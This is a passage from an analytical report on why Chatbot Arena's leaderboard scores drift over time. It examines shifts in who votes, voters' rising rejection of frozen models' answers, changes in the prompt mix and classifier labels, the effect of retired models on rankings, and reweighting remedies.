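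Far less is known about Arena's voters. *Chatbot Arena* reports that 77 percent of the votes collected by January 2024 were on English prompts and 5 percent on Chinese ones. In two later samples analysed in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), English made up 54 percent of battles in the summer of 2024 and 52.5 percent between April and July 2025. The English share appears to have fallen sharply in early 2024 and changed little since, though some of the fall may reflect how Arena chose the samples it released.

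In the Arena log that Chen and colleagues studied, which runs to August 2024 and contains 491,867 voter identifiers, the most active 1 percent cast 22 percent of the votes on frozen models. That is 4,000 to 5,000 identifiers, some of which may be shared office networks. Arena's scores could therefore have shifted if a few thousand enthusiasts had lost interest, though later growth has probably diluted their influence. On Showdown, by contrast, people with fewer than 20 battles account for 95 percent of the activity.

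The site received one or two thousand votes a day around the start of 2024. In January 2026, LMArena announced that its community had grown more than 25-fold in a year and had cast 50 million votes since the previous May, which works out at about 200,000 a day. The company claimed 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*.

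By the end of June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly visitors and 82 million votes, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. This total is far higher than Constantin's, perhaps partly because it includes votes on images, video and web design. By Arena's figures, about 96 percent of its votes arrived after April 2025, rather than roughly 70 percent.

The make-up of a pool that grew this fast probably changed, but nobody outside the company can check. The log to August 2024 gives each vote's time, the language of the prompt and a scrambled identifier, but not the voter's country, age, education or occupation. The 2025 sample that Caoui used identifies people only within a single session, so it can't even show whether a voter has come back.

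LMArena describes its participants as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no numbers. Caoui assumes that technically minded early adopters are over-represented. That is plausible, especially for the early years, but there appear to be no public data on the demographics of Arena's voters or how they have changed.

### Correcting for a changing mix of voters

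If a site recorded who its voters were, it could use post-stratification, a method survey researchers use when their sample doesn't match the population. The site would sort the votes by voter group, calculate the result within each group, and then average those results, weighting each group by a fixed share instead of its share of the votes cast.

Suppose two models, A and B, meet in two successive years. Nobody changes their mind, but older people join the site.

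| Age group | A's win rate against B | Share of votes, year 1 | Share of votes, year 2 | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 35 to 54 | 50% | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| 55 and over | 40% | 10% | 30% | 35% |
| **A's overall win rate** | | **55%** | **51%** | **49.5%** |

Without weighting, A leads B by 35 points in the first year and 7 points in the second. When the groups are weighted by their target shares, A's win rate is 0.30 × 60 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.35 × 40 = 49.5 percent in both years, so A trails B by about 3 points and the apparent decline disappears.

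The correction makes the result less precise because it gives a few older voters a large influence. In the first year, each vote from the oldest group has to count as 3.5 votes and each vote from the youngest as half a vote. A thousand votes weighted this way are about as informative as 560 unweighted ones.

Petrova and colleagues apply the same idea to model strengths. They estimate each model's overall strength and its adjustments for every group, and then average the adjustments using census shares:

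adjusted strength = overall strength + (age average + ethnicity average + politics average) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the sum of the three traits on the same scale as a single trait. Because the formula adds each trait's effect separately, it would miss a preference found only among people with a particular combination of traits, such as older Hispanic Republicans.

A more basic limit is that post-stratification corrects only for recorded traits. Suppose that half of the under-35s in the table are programmers, who choose A 80 percent of the time, and the other half choose it 40 percent of the time. If programmers then shrink to a quarter of the under-35s, that group's win rate falls from 60 to 50 percent. The age-weighted result drops from 49.5 to 46.5 percent, or by 21 rating points. Again nobody has changed their mind, but site operators who know only their voters' ages would conclude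 that A had become less popular. Estimating each voter's taste separately could in principle solve this, but most visitors cast too few votes.

Arena could already hold the mix of languages constant, since it records them. Caoui did something similar with topics, weighting Arena's prompts to match what people ask ChatGPT before estimating how much users had gained from better models. That makes the questions more typical, but Caoui acknowledges that the results still reflect the tastes of Arena's voters. The adjusted score can also change if people within a group change their standards or tastes, because the method holds only the size of each group constant.

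## Whether the same voters become harsher

Arena's voters appear to have changed their own standards. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 blind votes on pairs of frozen models and found that voters rejected the same models' answers more and more often between May 2023 and August 2024. Their evidence that the voters changed is good, though it doesn't rule out every other cause. The change is mainly in how often voters press "both are bad", and much less in which answer they choose when they pick one.

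### Comparing each pair of models with itself

Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4 percent of votes in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024, even though the models had improved a great deal. A typical model from the August 2024 battles would be expected to score 78 percent against a typical model from May 2023. If standards had stayed the same, voters should have rejected far fewer answers.

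A site-wide average can hide a change in voters' standards. Suppose voters reject both answers from an old, weak pair of models 20 percent of the time in January and 30 percent in June. For a newer, stronger pair, the rates are 5 and 15 percent. If the old pair accounts for 90 percent of battles in January and 10 percent in June, and the newer pair accounts for the rest, the overall rejection rate falls from 18.5 to 16.5 percent even though voters became harsher on both pairs.

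Chen and colleagues therefore compared each pair of models only with itself. They classified 106 models as frozen, of which 33 were dated snapshots such as gpt-4-0314 and 73 had published weights. They left out 23 names that could refer to a changing model, such as gemini-pro. That gave them 2,231 pairs, and they fitted this regression to the votes:

rejection = α_pair + β × months + γ × controls + error

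Here "rejection" is 1 if the vote is "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. α_pair is a separate baseline for each pair (a fixed effect), and β is the average change per month in the probability of a rejection. The controls are features of the prompt, such as its language, and γ stands for their effects. The main estimate leaves out the controls.

Each pair's baseline accounts for everything constant about its two models, including how good they are. In the example, the old pair has a higher baseline than the new one, and β captures the ten-point rise that both pairs share. As long as the models don't change, a positive β must come from the voters, their prompts or the platform, including how the site serves the models.

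The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.4 to 2.1. Chen and colleagues convert this to an annual rate of about 21 points, which is a fast rise given that the average rejection rate was 17.1 percent. However, 92 percent of the votes came from 2024, and half of all the votes were on pairs whose battles spanned about two months or less. The long-run trend is therefore estimated from many short, overlapping periods. Chen and colleagues' month-by-month estimates show a slower rise of 17.8 points over fifteen months, or about 14 a year. The regression estimate is higher because it gives most weight to 2024, when the rise was steeper.

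A simpler comparison, without regression, uses the fourteen pairs that had at least fifty votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The rejection rate rose for all fourteen, from an average of 15.5 percent to 23.3 percent. These pairs included some of the strongest models of 2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, as well as small open ones.

### What happened when voters did choose

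The extra rejections replaced decisive votes, whose share fell by 1.62 percentage points a month. The stronger model won about two-thirds of the remaining decisive votes, and this share showed no trend in 2024.

A small drift is still possible, because the estimate's 95 percent interval includes a rise or fall of up to 1.9 percentage points in the stronger model's share over the seven and a half months. At the average share of 66.5 percent, the stronger model leads by 119 Elo points. A change of 1.9 percentage points would move that lead by about 15 Elo points, which could reorder the models near the top of a leaderboard. The share is also an average over many pairs, so it might not change if voters' tastes shifted in a way that helped some strong models and hurt others.

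Within the same pairs, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell during 2023, at one point to 9.4 percentage points below its May level. From December onward it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 percentage points below. A pair that split its decisive votes 66.5 to 33.5 in 2024 would have split them about 71.5 to 28.5 in May 2023, so the stronger model's lead shrank from 160 rating points to 119. The trend line for the whole period does not show this fall because so few of the votes date from 2023. Less attentive voters could have caused it, and so could a decline in some of the stronger models. The fall may also be limited to the small set of models then on the site. The evidence that voters' relative judgments held steady therefore covers only the period from about December 2023.

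Under the simple pass-or-fail rule that makes severity cancel out, a stricter voter passes both answers less often. If voters pressed "tie" when both answers passed, ties should have become rarer, but they stayed at about 19 percent of votes. Rejections may have replaced ties and decisive votes in proportion to how common each was. Ties would then have fallen by about 0.4 percentage points a month, which is within the margin of error, but decisive votes fell slightly faster than they would have in that case. Or some voters may have switched from ties to rejections while others switched from picking a winner to calling a tie. Vote totals can't be used to detect such switches, but they are some evidence that voters weren't just applying a higher pass mark to each answer.

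Even if voters still compared the models the same way, the extra "both are bad" votes would bring scores closer together on a leaderboard that counts each one as half a win for both models. Between January and August 2024, the share of votes that picked a winner fell by about as much as in the earlier example, where a 75-point lead shrank to 59.

### Harder questions

Voters may have rejected more answers because they were asking harder questions. Chen and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for the prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags. An AI model assigned the tags to every prompt using the same written criteria, so a tag means the same thing in both years. With these controls, the trend fell only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. Controls for prompt length and follow-up questions brought it down to 1.57. On easy English prompts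 without follow-ups, the rise was 1.30 points a month.

The controls are crude, though. Two prompts can both be tagged as complex when one is much harder than the other, and the log doesn't contain the text of either. Together, the prompt controls explain just 2 percent of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues calculated that for unrecorded features of the prompts to account for the whole trend, recorded and unrecorded features together would have to explain 23 percent of the variation, assuming both are equally closely related to the date. If together they explained 10 percent, a rise of 0.98 points a month would remain.

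A natural test would track verdicts on identical prompts over time. The closest available check uses prompts marked in the log as recurring often. The rejection rate on those prompts rose by 1.61 points a month, but there were few such votes and the increase is within the margin of error. So harder questions probably explain part of the overall rise, and the public log can't show how much.

### Changes to the models and the site

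People who complain that a chatbot has become worse are sometimes right. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite found that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently in June 2023 than it had in March. A dated snapshot of a model shouldn't change like that, but the way it is hosted can change, which often alters the length of its answers. Chen and colleagues therefore checked answer lengths for 40 frozen models and found that only eight were stable by their strict criterion. Answers from Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, grew 5.9 percent longer each month.

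The rejection rate also rose for the stable models, but more slowly. Most of this difference disappears after dividing each group's monthly rise by its average rejection rate, because voters rejected the stable models' answers less often to begin with. Without this adjustment, the slower rise might suggest that changes in serving explain about a third of the overall trend.

| Votes on frozen pairs | Rise per month (points) | Average rejection rate | Rise relative to average |
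|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.71 | 17.1% | 10% |
| Both models with published weights | 2.12 | 23.2% | 9% |
| Both models dated OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 | 13.0% | 11% |
| Both models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 11.9% | 10% |
| Both models dated snapshots with stable answer length | 0.97 | 10.8% | 9% |
| Pairs judged over at least six months | 1.10 | 12.4% | 9% |

A rise of about a tenth of the average every month, in such different groups, seems more likely to have a common cause than to result from a series of separate changes to models.

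Changes to the website could be a common cause. The public code for Arena's battle page changed 56 times during the period, including eleven large changes. Between the changes, rejections kept rising by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely the period is divided. The rejection rate jumped up or down by an average of 1.6 points at the large changes, and by the same amount at 36 arbitrary dates. This suggests that website changes don't explain the rise, although visitors may have seen the changes later than the dates recorded in the code.

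Rejections of the same pairs jumped suddenly twice, by 5.0 points in mid-May 2024, just after OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared on the site, and by 8.7 points on 7 August, when daily traffic rose by almost a third. People's standards are unlikely to rise that much overnight, so an influx of different visitors, or a change to the site that the code history doesn't show, seems more likely. The trend doesn't depend on the August jump, since it is still 1.56 points a month without the final week.

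### Correcting for the shared rise

Chen and colleagues also tested whether votes on other models could predict the rise in a given model's rejection rate. For each of 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes, they estimated how much the rejection rate changed from month to month in battles that didn't involve that model, and subtracted this change from the model's own rate. If a model's rejection rate rose from 15 to 22 percent while the rate for other pairs rose by 6 points, its corrected rise would be 1 point.

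Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average decline was 0.19 points a month, and only three models still appeared to be getting significantly worse. The correction for each model uses none of that model's own votes, so this is strong evidence against companies having quietly degraded particular models. It doesn't show whether voters became stricter or questions became harder, because either change would affect all the models at once.

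The correction would still be useful to a site that wanted to report how acceptable its models' answers are by a fixed standard. The site would have to keep some frozen models in circulation, as Arena did by accident, and subtract the monthly change in their rejection rate. Anyone who tracked only one model's rejection rate would mistake the shared rise for a fault in that model. But the correction also removes any effect of harder questions, which some leaderboard users might want to keep.

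### New voters or stricter ones

Research on online reviews usually attributes falling ratings of an unchanged product to changes in who reviews it. Early buyers, for example, tend to like a product more than later buyers do. If the only change on Arena had been strict newcomers replacing lenient early users, the people who stayed would have kept voting as before.

Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared in the log over at least a month. These were only 6 percent of the identifiers but accounted for 29 percent of the votes on frozen pairs. Within the same identifier, the rejection rate rose by 1.90 points a month. In a stricter comparison, limited to cases in which the same identifier had judged the same two models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, although with just 11,642 votes the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 3.6.

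Newcomers also became harsher. In the first recorded votes from each identifier, the rejection rate for the same pair was 1.25 points higher for each month later the voter arrived. By August 2024, the rejection rate among first votes was 11.6 points higher than it had been for the same models in May 2023. Changes in who voted and changes in how individual voters judged therefore both seem to have raised the rejection rate.

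The weakness in both comparisons is that they track internet addresses instead of people. New people on a shared address can look like an existing voter who has become stricter. Internet providers also often reassign addresses, and a regular voter with a new address will look like a newcomer. What seems to be a difference between generations of voters may therefore partly be a change in how the same people vote.

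Shared addresses probably don't explain the whole rise within identifiers. Large shared networks should be among the busiest identifiers, but leaving out the busiest 1 percent reduces the rise only from 1.90 to 1.83 points a month. Even if newcomers had steadily replaced everyone behind an address, its rejection rate should have risen only at about the newcomers' pace of 1.25 points a month.

Practice on the site may account for some of the difference. In any given month, votes from people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be rejections than other votes. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier votes, the rise within identifiers fell to 1.50 points a month. People who return for weeks to compare chatbots are also unusual, and the many visitors who voted once and left may have changed differently.

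### Why standards might rise

Chen and colleagues explain the harsher verdicts with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book. According to the theory, people judge a thing against a reference level that combines their past experiences of similar things. Lukewarm water feels cool to someone who has just got out of a hot bath. Similarly, an answer that impressed people in 2023 may disappoint them once they are used to better ones.

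The theory would explain why newcomers arrived with higher standards, since by 2024 many of them would have used good chatbots elsewhere. It would also explain why the site-wide rejection rate barely moved while the models improved so much. Psychologists describe a similar pattern in happiness, called the hedonic treadmill, in which people's expectations rise with their circumstances and leave them about as satisfied as before.

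If the reference level combines months of experience, one more answer should hardly change it. For example, if it were a simple average and a voter had seen 200 answers from models with an average rating of 1,000, an answer from a model rated 1,200 would raise it to only about 1,001. Chen and colleagues could test for a quicker effect because the site, not the voter, chooses which models appear. Voters were no harsher after a battle with a stronger model. A 100-point increase in the rating of the better model in the previous battle changed the chance of a rejection by −0.11 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Comparing votes within the same identifier gave −0.25 percentage points, so voters were slightly more lenient, if anything. The result rules out a strong short-term contrast, but it only weakly supports slow adaptation, because one would expect the same result if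 voters didn't adapt at all.

Better evidence would show that people who had used better AI were stricter, but the log doesn't record what other AI its voters had used. Verdicts did grow harsher closely in line with the average rating of the models on Arena, but that rating rose almost linearly over time. Anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as press coverage of AI's mistakes, would fit equally well.

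We also can't tell from the votes whether voters have raised their standards or are checking answers more closely. Someone who has learned to run a chatbot's code or look up its references will reject answers they would once have accepted, even if their idea of a good answer is the same. If voters have become better at finding real faults, their later verdicts are more accurate, and a site that corrected for the drift by adjusting them to match those of 2023 would lose information. The stronger model did not do better in direct comparisons in 2024, as might be expected if voters were checking more closely, but they may have been finding more faults in both answers.

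An experiment could separate some of these possibilities. Chen and colleagues suggest giving some people a stronger AI and others a weaker one to use on similar tasks, then asking everyone to rate the same saved answers.

### Evidence from synthetic speech

Researchers who study computer-generated speech have come closer to such an experiment, because they can play old recordings to new listeners. In a standard test, listeners rate how natural a voice sounds from 1 to 5, and the average is the system's mean opinion score. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate some of the best systems from a 2013 competition alongside modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013.

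The order of the systems changes much less than their scores. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) reports new ratings of 187 systems, most of them from competitions held between 2008 and 2020. The correlation between new and original scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 across the individual competitions and a set of systems from a speech toolkit, although the typical difference between the scores reached 0.77 points in some competitions. Like Arena's voters in 2024, the new listeners mostly agreed with earlier judges about which systems were better but disagreed about how good they were.

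Over shorter periods, even the absolute scores can be stable. Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, repeated 113 of Google's listening tests, all from the previous fourteen months or so, and found no sign that scores had fallen. They also found that comparisons between two systems were more repeatable when listeners heard both and said which was better. The original and repeated results of those tests had a correlation of 0.975, compared with 0.835 when the comparisons used scores from separate tests of each system. *Chatbot Arena* asked visitors to compare answers for a similar reason, because it would be hard to get so many users to grade by the same standard.

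The speech results are weaker evidence for slow adaptation. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from the Irish research centre ADAPT, reports that later experiments by the same three researchers showed that a system's score depends on the quality of the other systems in the test. Much of the one-point drop may therefore have come from hearing old and modern voices in one session rather than from years of getting used to better ones. Arena's voters showed no such effect from one battle to the next, but they had seen only a couple of answers in the previous battle. Each of Cooper and Yamagishi's listeners heard 187 systems.

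### Why marketplace ratings rise instead

Ratings drift upward on many online marketplaces. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a large site where employers hire freelancers and rate them afterwards. The share of jobs rated five stars grew from 33 to 85 percent in six years. Some of the work may have improved, but the paper attributes more than half of the rise in scores to falling standards. For example, employers who described the work as "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

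Filippas and colleagues think employers are reluctant to harm the people they rate. Once most freelancers have five stars, a four-star rating does more damage than it used to, so employers become even more generous. A good test of this explanation came when the site began collecting private ratings that neither the freelancers nor future employers could see. The private ratings fell over time while the public ratings of the same jobs rose. After ten months, the site began showing future employers each freelancer's average private rating, and the private ratings started to rise too.

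Arena's voters are in much the same position as employers who rate freelancers privately. They don't know which model they are judging, and a harsh vote doesn't put anyone's next job at risk. The pressure that inflates marketplace ratings is therefore mostly absent, which may be why votes on Arena drifted towards harshness instead. Whether ratings rise or fall over time seems to depend on how giving a bad rating affects the rater, as well as on what the rater has come to expect.

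### After August 2024

The log that Chen and colleagues used ends in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Peter Gostev of Arena gave later figures in a talk, AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026). In battles between the top 25 models, voters rejected both answers about 17 to 20 percent of the time before reasoning models, about 12 percent after o1 and about 9 percent by early 2026. On difficult software questions, the rate fell from 23.5 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 13 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

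Up to August 2024, rising standards had roughly cancelled out the improvement in the models, but after that the improvement outweighed any rise in standards. Standards may still have been rising, because Gostev didn't hold the models fixed, and better models can lower the rejection rate even as voters become harder to please. Votes from the two periods are also hard to compare. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that by July 2025, visitors could continue a conversation with two new models after voting, and the site gave those models answers from the previous round as context. A vote on one pair of models could then depend partly on what an earlier pair had written.

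Gostev thinks users' expectations have changed, and so, by a great deal, have the questions they ask. He gives this as a reason dissatisfaction has sometimes risen in particular subjects even though the models have not become worse.

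## Changes in what voters ask and how votes are collected

Each kind of question affects a model's score in proportion to how often visitors ask it. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 percent of battles about code and in 50 percent of all other battles. A's overall win rate is then:

win rate = code share × 60% + other share × 50%

If code makes up 19 percent of the battles, A wins 51.9 percent overall and leads B by 13 rating points. If code makes up 26 percent, A wins 52.6 percent and leads by 18 points. The prompt mix therefore sets hidden weights on each model's strengths and weaknesses. Nobody at the leaderboard chooses these weights, and they can change from month to month.

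### How the questions have changed

The code shares in this example are close to Arena's own. Coding made up 19 percent of the first 1.5 million votes, according to slides the *Chatbot Arena* team presented in 2024, and 26 percent of recent prompts in data LMArena released in July 2025. The 19 percent figure covers every vote since the site opened, so coding's share of new votes may already have been higher in 2024.

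The languages changed more. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that prompts in languages other than English rose from 24 percent in April 2023 to 44 percent in January 2025. Russian grew from 1 percent to 16 percent by December 2024. A model that won 60 percent of its Russian battles and half of the rest would have gained 10 points from that growth alone. Chinese followed a different path. It made up 5 to 7 percent of prompts in 2023, jumped to 16 percent in March 2024, when Arena opened a Chinese leaderboard, and was back at 6 percent by January 2025. (Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on Arena. Their figures for late 2024 probably come mainly from battles involving Cohere's models, but this should matter little for languages, since visitors don't know which models they will get.)

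Later figures are less complete. In November 2025, Arena classed about a third of its prompts as hard and 5.5 percent as expert-level. Since March 2026, it has also converted chat sessions into battles. These contain longer and harder prompts than ordinary battles, and more coding, but Arena doesn't say by how much. Events elsewhere can also change the mix of prompts. In the summer of 2025, Google's popular image generator, nano-banana, drew so many visitors that people requested pictures in battles between models that couldn't produce them. Arena now filters out these requests.

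Many visitors ask the same questions. Singh and colleagues examined about 197,000 single-question conversations that reached Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025, and removing repeats shrank the set by 20 percent on average. Of the prompts from December, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. Such repeats would help detect changes in voters, because the question stays the same. However, Arena limits the copies it keeps of its most frequent prompts so that a few popular questions don't dominate the scores, which removes about 10 percent of all votes. In one public set of Arena votes, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, almost no prompt recurs with a different pair of models.

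A predictable mix of prompts also helps developers who have seen earlier ones. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, taking 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples from Arena. The versions won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of comparisons against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, but their scores on a general knowledge test did not improve. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that an AI judge decided those comparisons, so they don't show how much a model would gain on the live site. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect. However, developers can tune a new model, but not a frozen one, to current prompts, so the prompt mix may favour newer models even when it is stable.

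### When the labels change

Some of the recorded changes in the prompt mix come from changes in how Arena labels prompts. An AI model assigns each prompt to its categories. The share of instruction-following prompts dropped steeply in 2025, and LMArena attributes most of the drop to the switch from Llama 3 70B to DeepSeek-V3 as the classifier.

LMArena tested both classifiers on a small set of prompts. It counted a prompt as belonging to a category if at least two of four large AI models placed it there. Of the prompts that the old classifier labelled as instruction following, 57 percent belonged in that category (its precision), and it found 89 percent of the prompts that belonged (its recall). The new classifier's precision was 89 percent and its recall was 70 percent.

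Dividing recall by precision gives the number of prompts a classifier labels for every prompt that belongs in the category. For every 100 true instruction-following prompts, the old classifier labelled 157 prompts and the new one labels 79. The recorded share would therefore have halved even if visitors had kept asking the same questions. The table applies this calculation to all four categories in LMArena's test.

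| Category | Labelled per 100 true prompts, old | Labelled per 100 true prompts, new | Change from the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 157 | 79 | −50% |
| Hard prompts | 63 | 76 | +20% |
| Mathematics | 112 | 108 | −4% |
| Creative writing | 98 | 98 | 0% |

LMArena also reports a substantial rise in hard prompts, to 37 percent, but doesn't mention the classifier. If LMArena changed the classifier for that category too, as the test suggests, an unchanged share of 31 percent would have appeared to rise to 37. A classifier change can't explain the fall in creative writing. The test set was small, so these percentages are rough.

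Arena handled a later change better. In October 2025 it narrowed its coding category to exclude prompts that merely looked like code and applied the new rule to old prompts too, so the category's older and newer votes remained comparable.

### Retired models and a changing mix

A change in what voters ask distorts rankings most when some models have been retired. Singh and colleagues showed this by simulating four models, A to D, and two types of task. The first thousand battles were mostly on task 1, and task 2 gradually took over during the next thousand. All four models stayed throughout one run, while in the other D was retired after the first thousand battles. Retiring D lowered A and D in the final ranking and raised B and C.

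A simplified version shows why. In it, the first half consists entirely of task 1 and the second half entirely of task 2, and every pair of active models meets equally often. The table uses the win rates that Singh and colleagues chose, counting ties as half a win.

| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 | Whole record if all stay | Whole record if D retires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
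| A against C | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% | 55% | 90% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% | 40% | 70% |

If all four models stay, a Bradley–Terry fit puts A first, B 9 points behind, D 66 behind and C 84 behind. If D retires, B comes first, 75 points ahead of A, while C is 14 points behind A and D is 157 behind. D falls to last place because its record covers only the task it is bad at. B gains the most because it keeps its easy wins over D and is never compared with D on task 2. B now ranks above A even though A still wins most of their direct battles, so D's retirement distorts the comparison between two models that stayed.

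These scores give each pair of models equal weight, which is roughly what Arena's reweighting is meant to achieve. The reweighting doesn't help here because it doesn't account for what voters asked. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model gives old votes the same weight as new ones, so D's early record doesn't lose weight over time either.

The simulation exaggerates the likely size of the problem. B's win rate against D changes from 90 to 20 percent between the tasks, which would be very unusual for two real chatbots of similar overall strength. A single retired opponent also matters much less on a leaderboard with hundreds of models. But retirement is common. Of 243 public models that Singh and colleagues tracked, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, while Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. The inactive share was 88 to 89 percent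 among models with open weights or open source code and 80 percent among proprietary ones.

Retiring models can also leave too few battles connecting the remaining ones. In a second simulation, with seven models and a single kind of task, the ranking was correct when every model could be paired with every other. When each was paired with only some of the others, the four weakest were ranked in the wrong order.

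If Arena kept every model in circulation, each pair's record would contain the same mix of old and new questions. A change in that mix could still alter the ranking, but no model would keep an advantage from questions its rivals had faced at a different time. This works in the simulation because all four models are there from the start. A model released in 2026 has no record on the questions voters asked in 2023, which is why a gap remained between the identical models in the earlier example even when the older one stayed in circulation.

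Continuous sampling also doesn't determine which mix of tasks is right. Singh and colleagues treat the ranking with all four models present as the true one, which is correct for an equal mix of the two tasks. Someone who only cares about task 2 would want D ranked second instead of third.

### Arena's reply

LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says a public list now includes all of them. Arena may retire a model that has been withdrawn or superseded, or when several companies offer something better and cheaper. These reasons are sensible because most visitors have little use for answers from an outdated chatbot. The list makes the problem easier to study but doesn't correct the retired models' scores.

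The reply doesn't discuss the simulation with changing tasks, but it argues that new votes quickly remove any advantage a company gains by testing many versions privately and releasing the best. Even if that is true, it doesn't apply to retired models, because they receive no new votes.

LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. The 2026 policy also allows extra battles for new models. As a result, a model may collect many of its votes soon after its release, which weights its score towards the questions people were asking at the time.

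### Answers carried over from earlier votes

A site redesign on 27 May 2025 changed what some votes measure. When a visitor continued a conversation after voting, both newly drawn models received the winning answer as context. If the visitor had voted for a tie or "both are bad", each new model received the previous answer from its own side of the screen. In the July 2025 data, about 70 percent of votes were the first in their conversation, and one conversation had 118 votes.

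LMArena compared scores based only on first votes with scores based on all votes. Including the later votes lowered the score of every Gemini model and raised those of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A model that retired before the redesign has no later votes, so its score can't be compared directly with those of newer models. An analyst can avoid this by using first votes only. (Voters' measured preferences about length and formatting, at least, stayed fairly stable over this time.)

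Gemini 2.5 Pro's results declined much less in the second round when another Gemini model had written the winning answer before it. LMArena suggests that Gemini models do better when they continue from their own family's answers. Another possible explanation is that when a Gemini answer has just won, the visitor or the topic is more likely than usual to suit Gemini, so the next Gemini model should do well whatever context it receives. The site could distinguish between these explanations by choosing at random which earlier answer to pass on. The same comparison gave mixed results for OpenAI's models, so the effect doesn't seem to be general.

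Arena found something similar in the chat sessions it converts into battles. Models from the same company as the earlier answers had an advantage, and voters favoured the answer on the left. In May 2026 Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate the average advantage and remove it from the scores.

On its video leaderboards, members of a chat community could at first vote on videos that other people had requested, but since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. That person knows what the video was supposed to show, and may judge it differently from someone who didn't request it.

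### Separate leaderboards for separate topics

The simplest remedy for a changing prompt mix is to rank models separately for each kind of question. Arena has many such leaderboards, meant to assess models' strengths and weaknesses in more detail. If coding grows from 19 to 26 percent of prompts, the coding leaderboard gets more votes, but they are all still about code. Arena also publishes its past leaderboards by category and date. If a model's overall score changed while its category scores stayed the same, a change in the prompt mix would be a likely cause.

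Questions can still change within a category. People who once asked for a short function may now ask for a whole application, but both count as coding, so the label alone doesn't show the change. Categories also overlap, so a rise in Russian prompts can change the coding leaderboard too.

Scores are less precise in smaller categories. For a model facing equally strong opponents, Singh and colleagues calculate a standard error of about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. With 3,000 votes, that is 6 points. If 5.5 percent of those votes, or 165, are on expert prompts, the standard error of the model's expert score is 27 points. Most of the differences near the top of a leaderboard would be too small to detect with an error that large.

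### Reweighting to a fixed mix

Leaderboard operators can instead keep a single ranking and hold the mix of questions constant. To do this, they can apply the post-stratification described earlier to the questions in each model pair's battles rather than to groups of voters.

In the simplified simulation, suppose that a tenth of the early battles had been on task 2 and that the target is an equal split. Each of D's votes on task 2 would then count as 5 votes (50 percent divided by 10 percent), and each of its votes on task 1 as 0.56. With the other pairs weighted to the same split, the expected ranking is again A, B, D, C. Reweighting reduces precision, however, and D's 500 or so battles would be only as informative as 180 unweighted ones. It also would not work if D had never faced task 2, because D would have no votes on that task to weight.

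In their study of battles between related models, Bakshi and colleagues reweighted each pair's votes to match the prompt mix of unrelated pairs. Their estimates of vote decisiveness changed by at most 0.01, so differences in the measured prompt mix don't explain their result. However, the researchers warn that sorting prompts into 20 topics can't remove all differences between them.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) avoids fixed categories by estimating a separate set of model strengths for every prompt. To rank models for a chosen collection of prompts, it calculates the expected win rate for each pair of models on each prompt, averages these rates over the collection, and fits a new Bradley–Terry model to the averages. The collection could be the questions from one month of 2023 or those that one company's staff ask.

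Averaging the scores would give a different answer from averaging the win rates. If A leads B by 400 points on half the prompts and is level with B on the rest, the average lead is 200 points. But A's win rates are 91 and 50 percent, and their average, 70.5 percent, corresponds to a lead of only 151 points.

The method would be exact if the models' strengths on each prompt were known. In practice they are estimates, and for a retired model they can be guesses about questions unlike any it received. The limit that Aiyer and Shao describe also remains, because single votes show how often a model wins but not how useful it is on average. Repeated comparisons by the same person on the same task would solve this, and in theory only a few are needed, but a battle normally yields one vote.

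Reweighting also doesn't change the votes themselves. To estimate how a 2023 model would do on today's questions, a site has to give extra weight to the few early votes on similar questions, and those votes reflect the standards and tastes of 2023 voters.

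## Changes in the style voters favour

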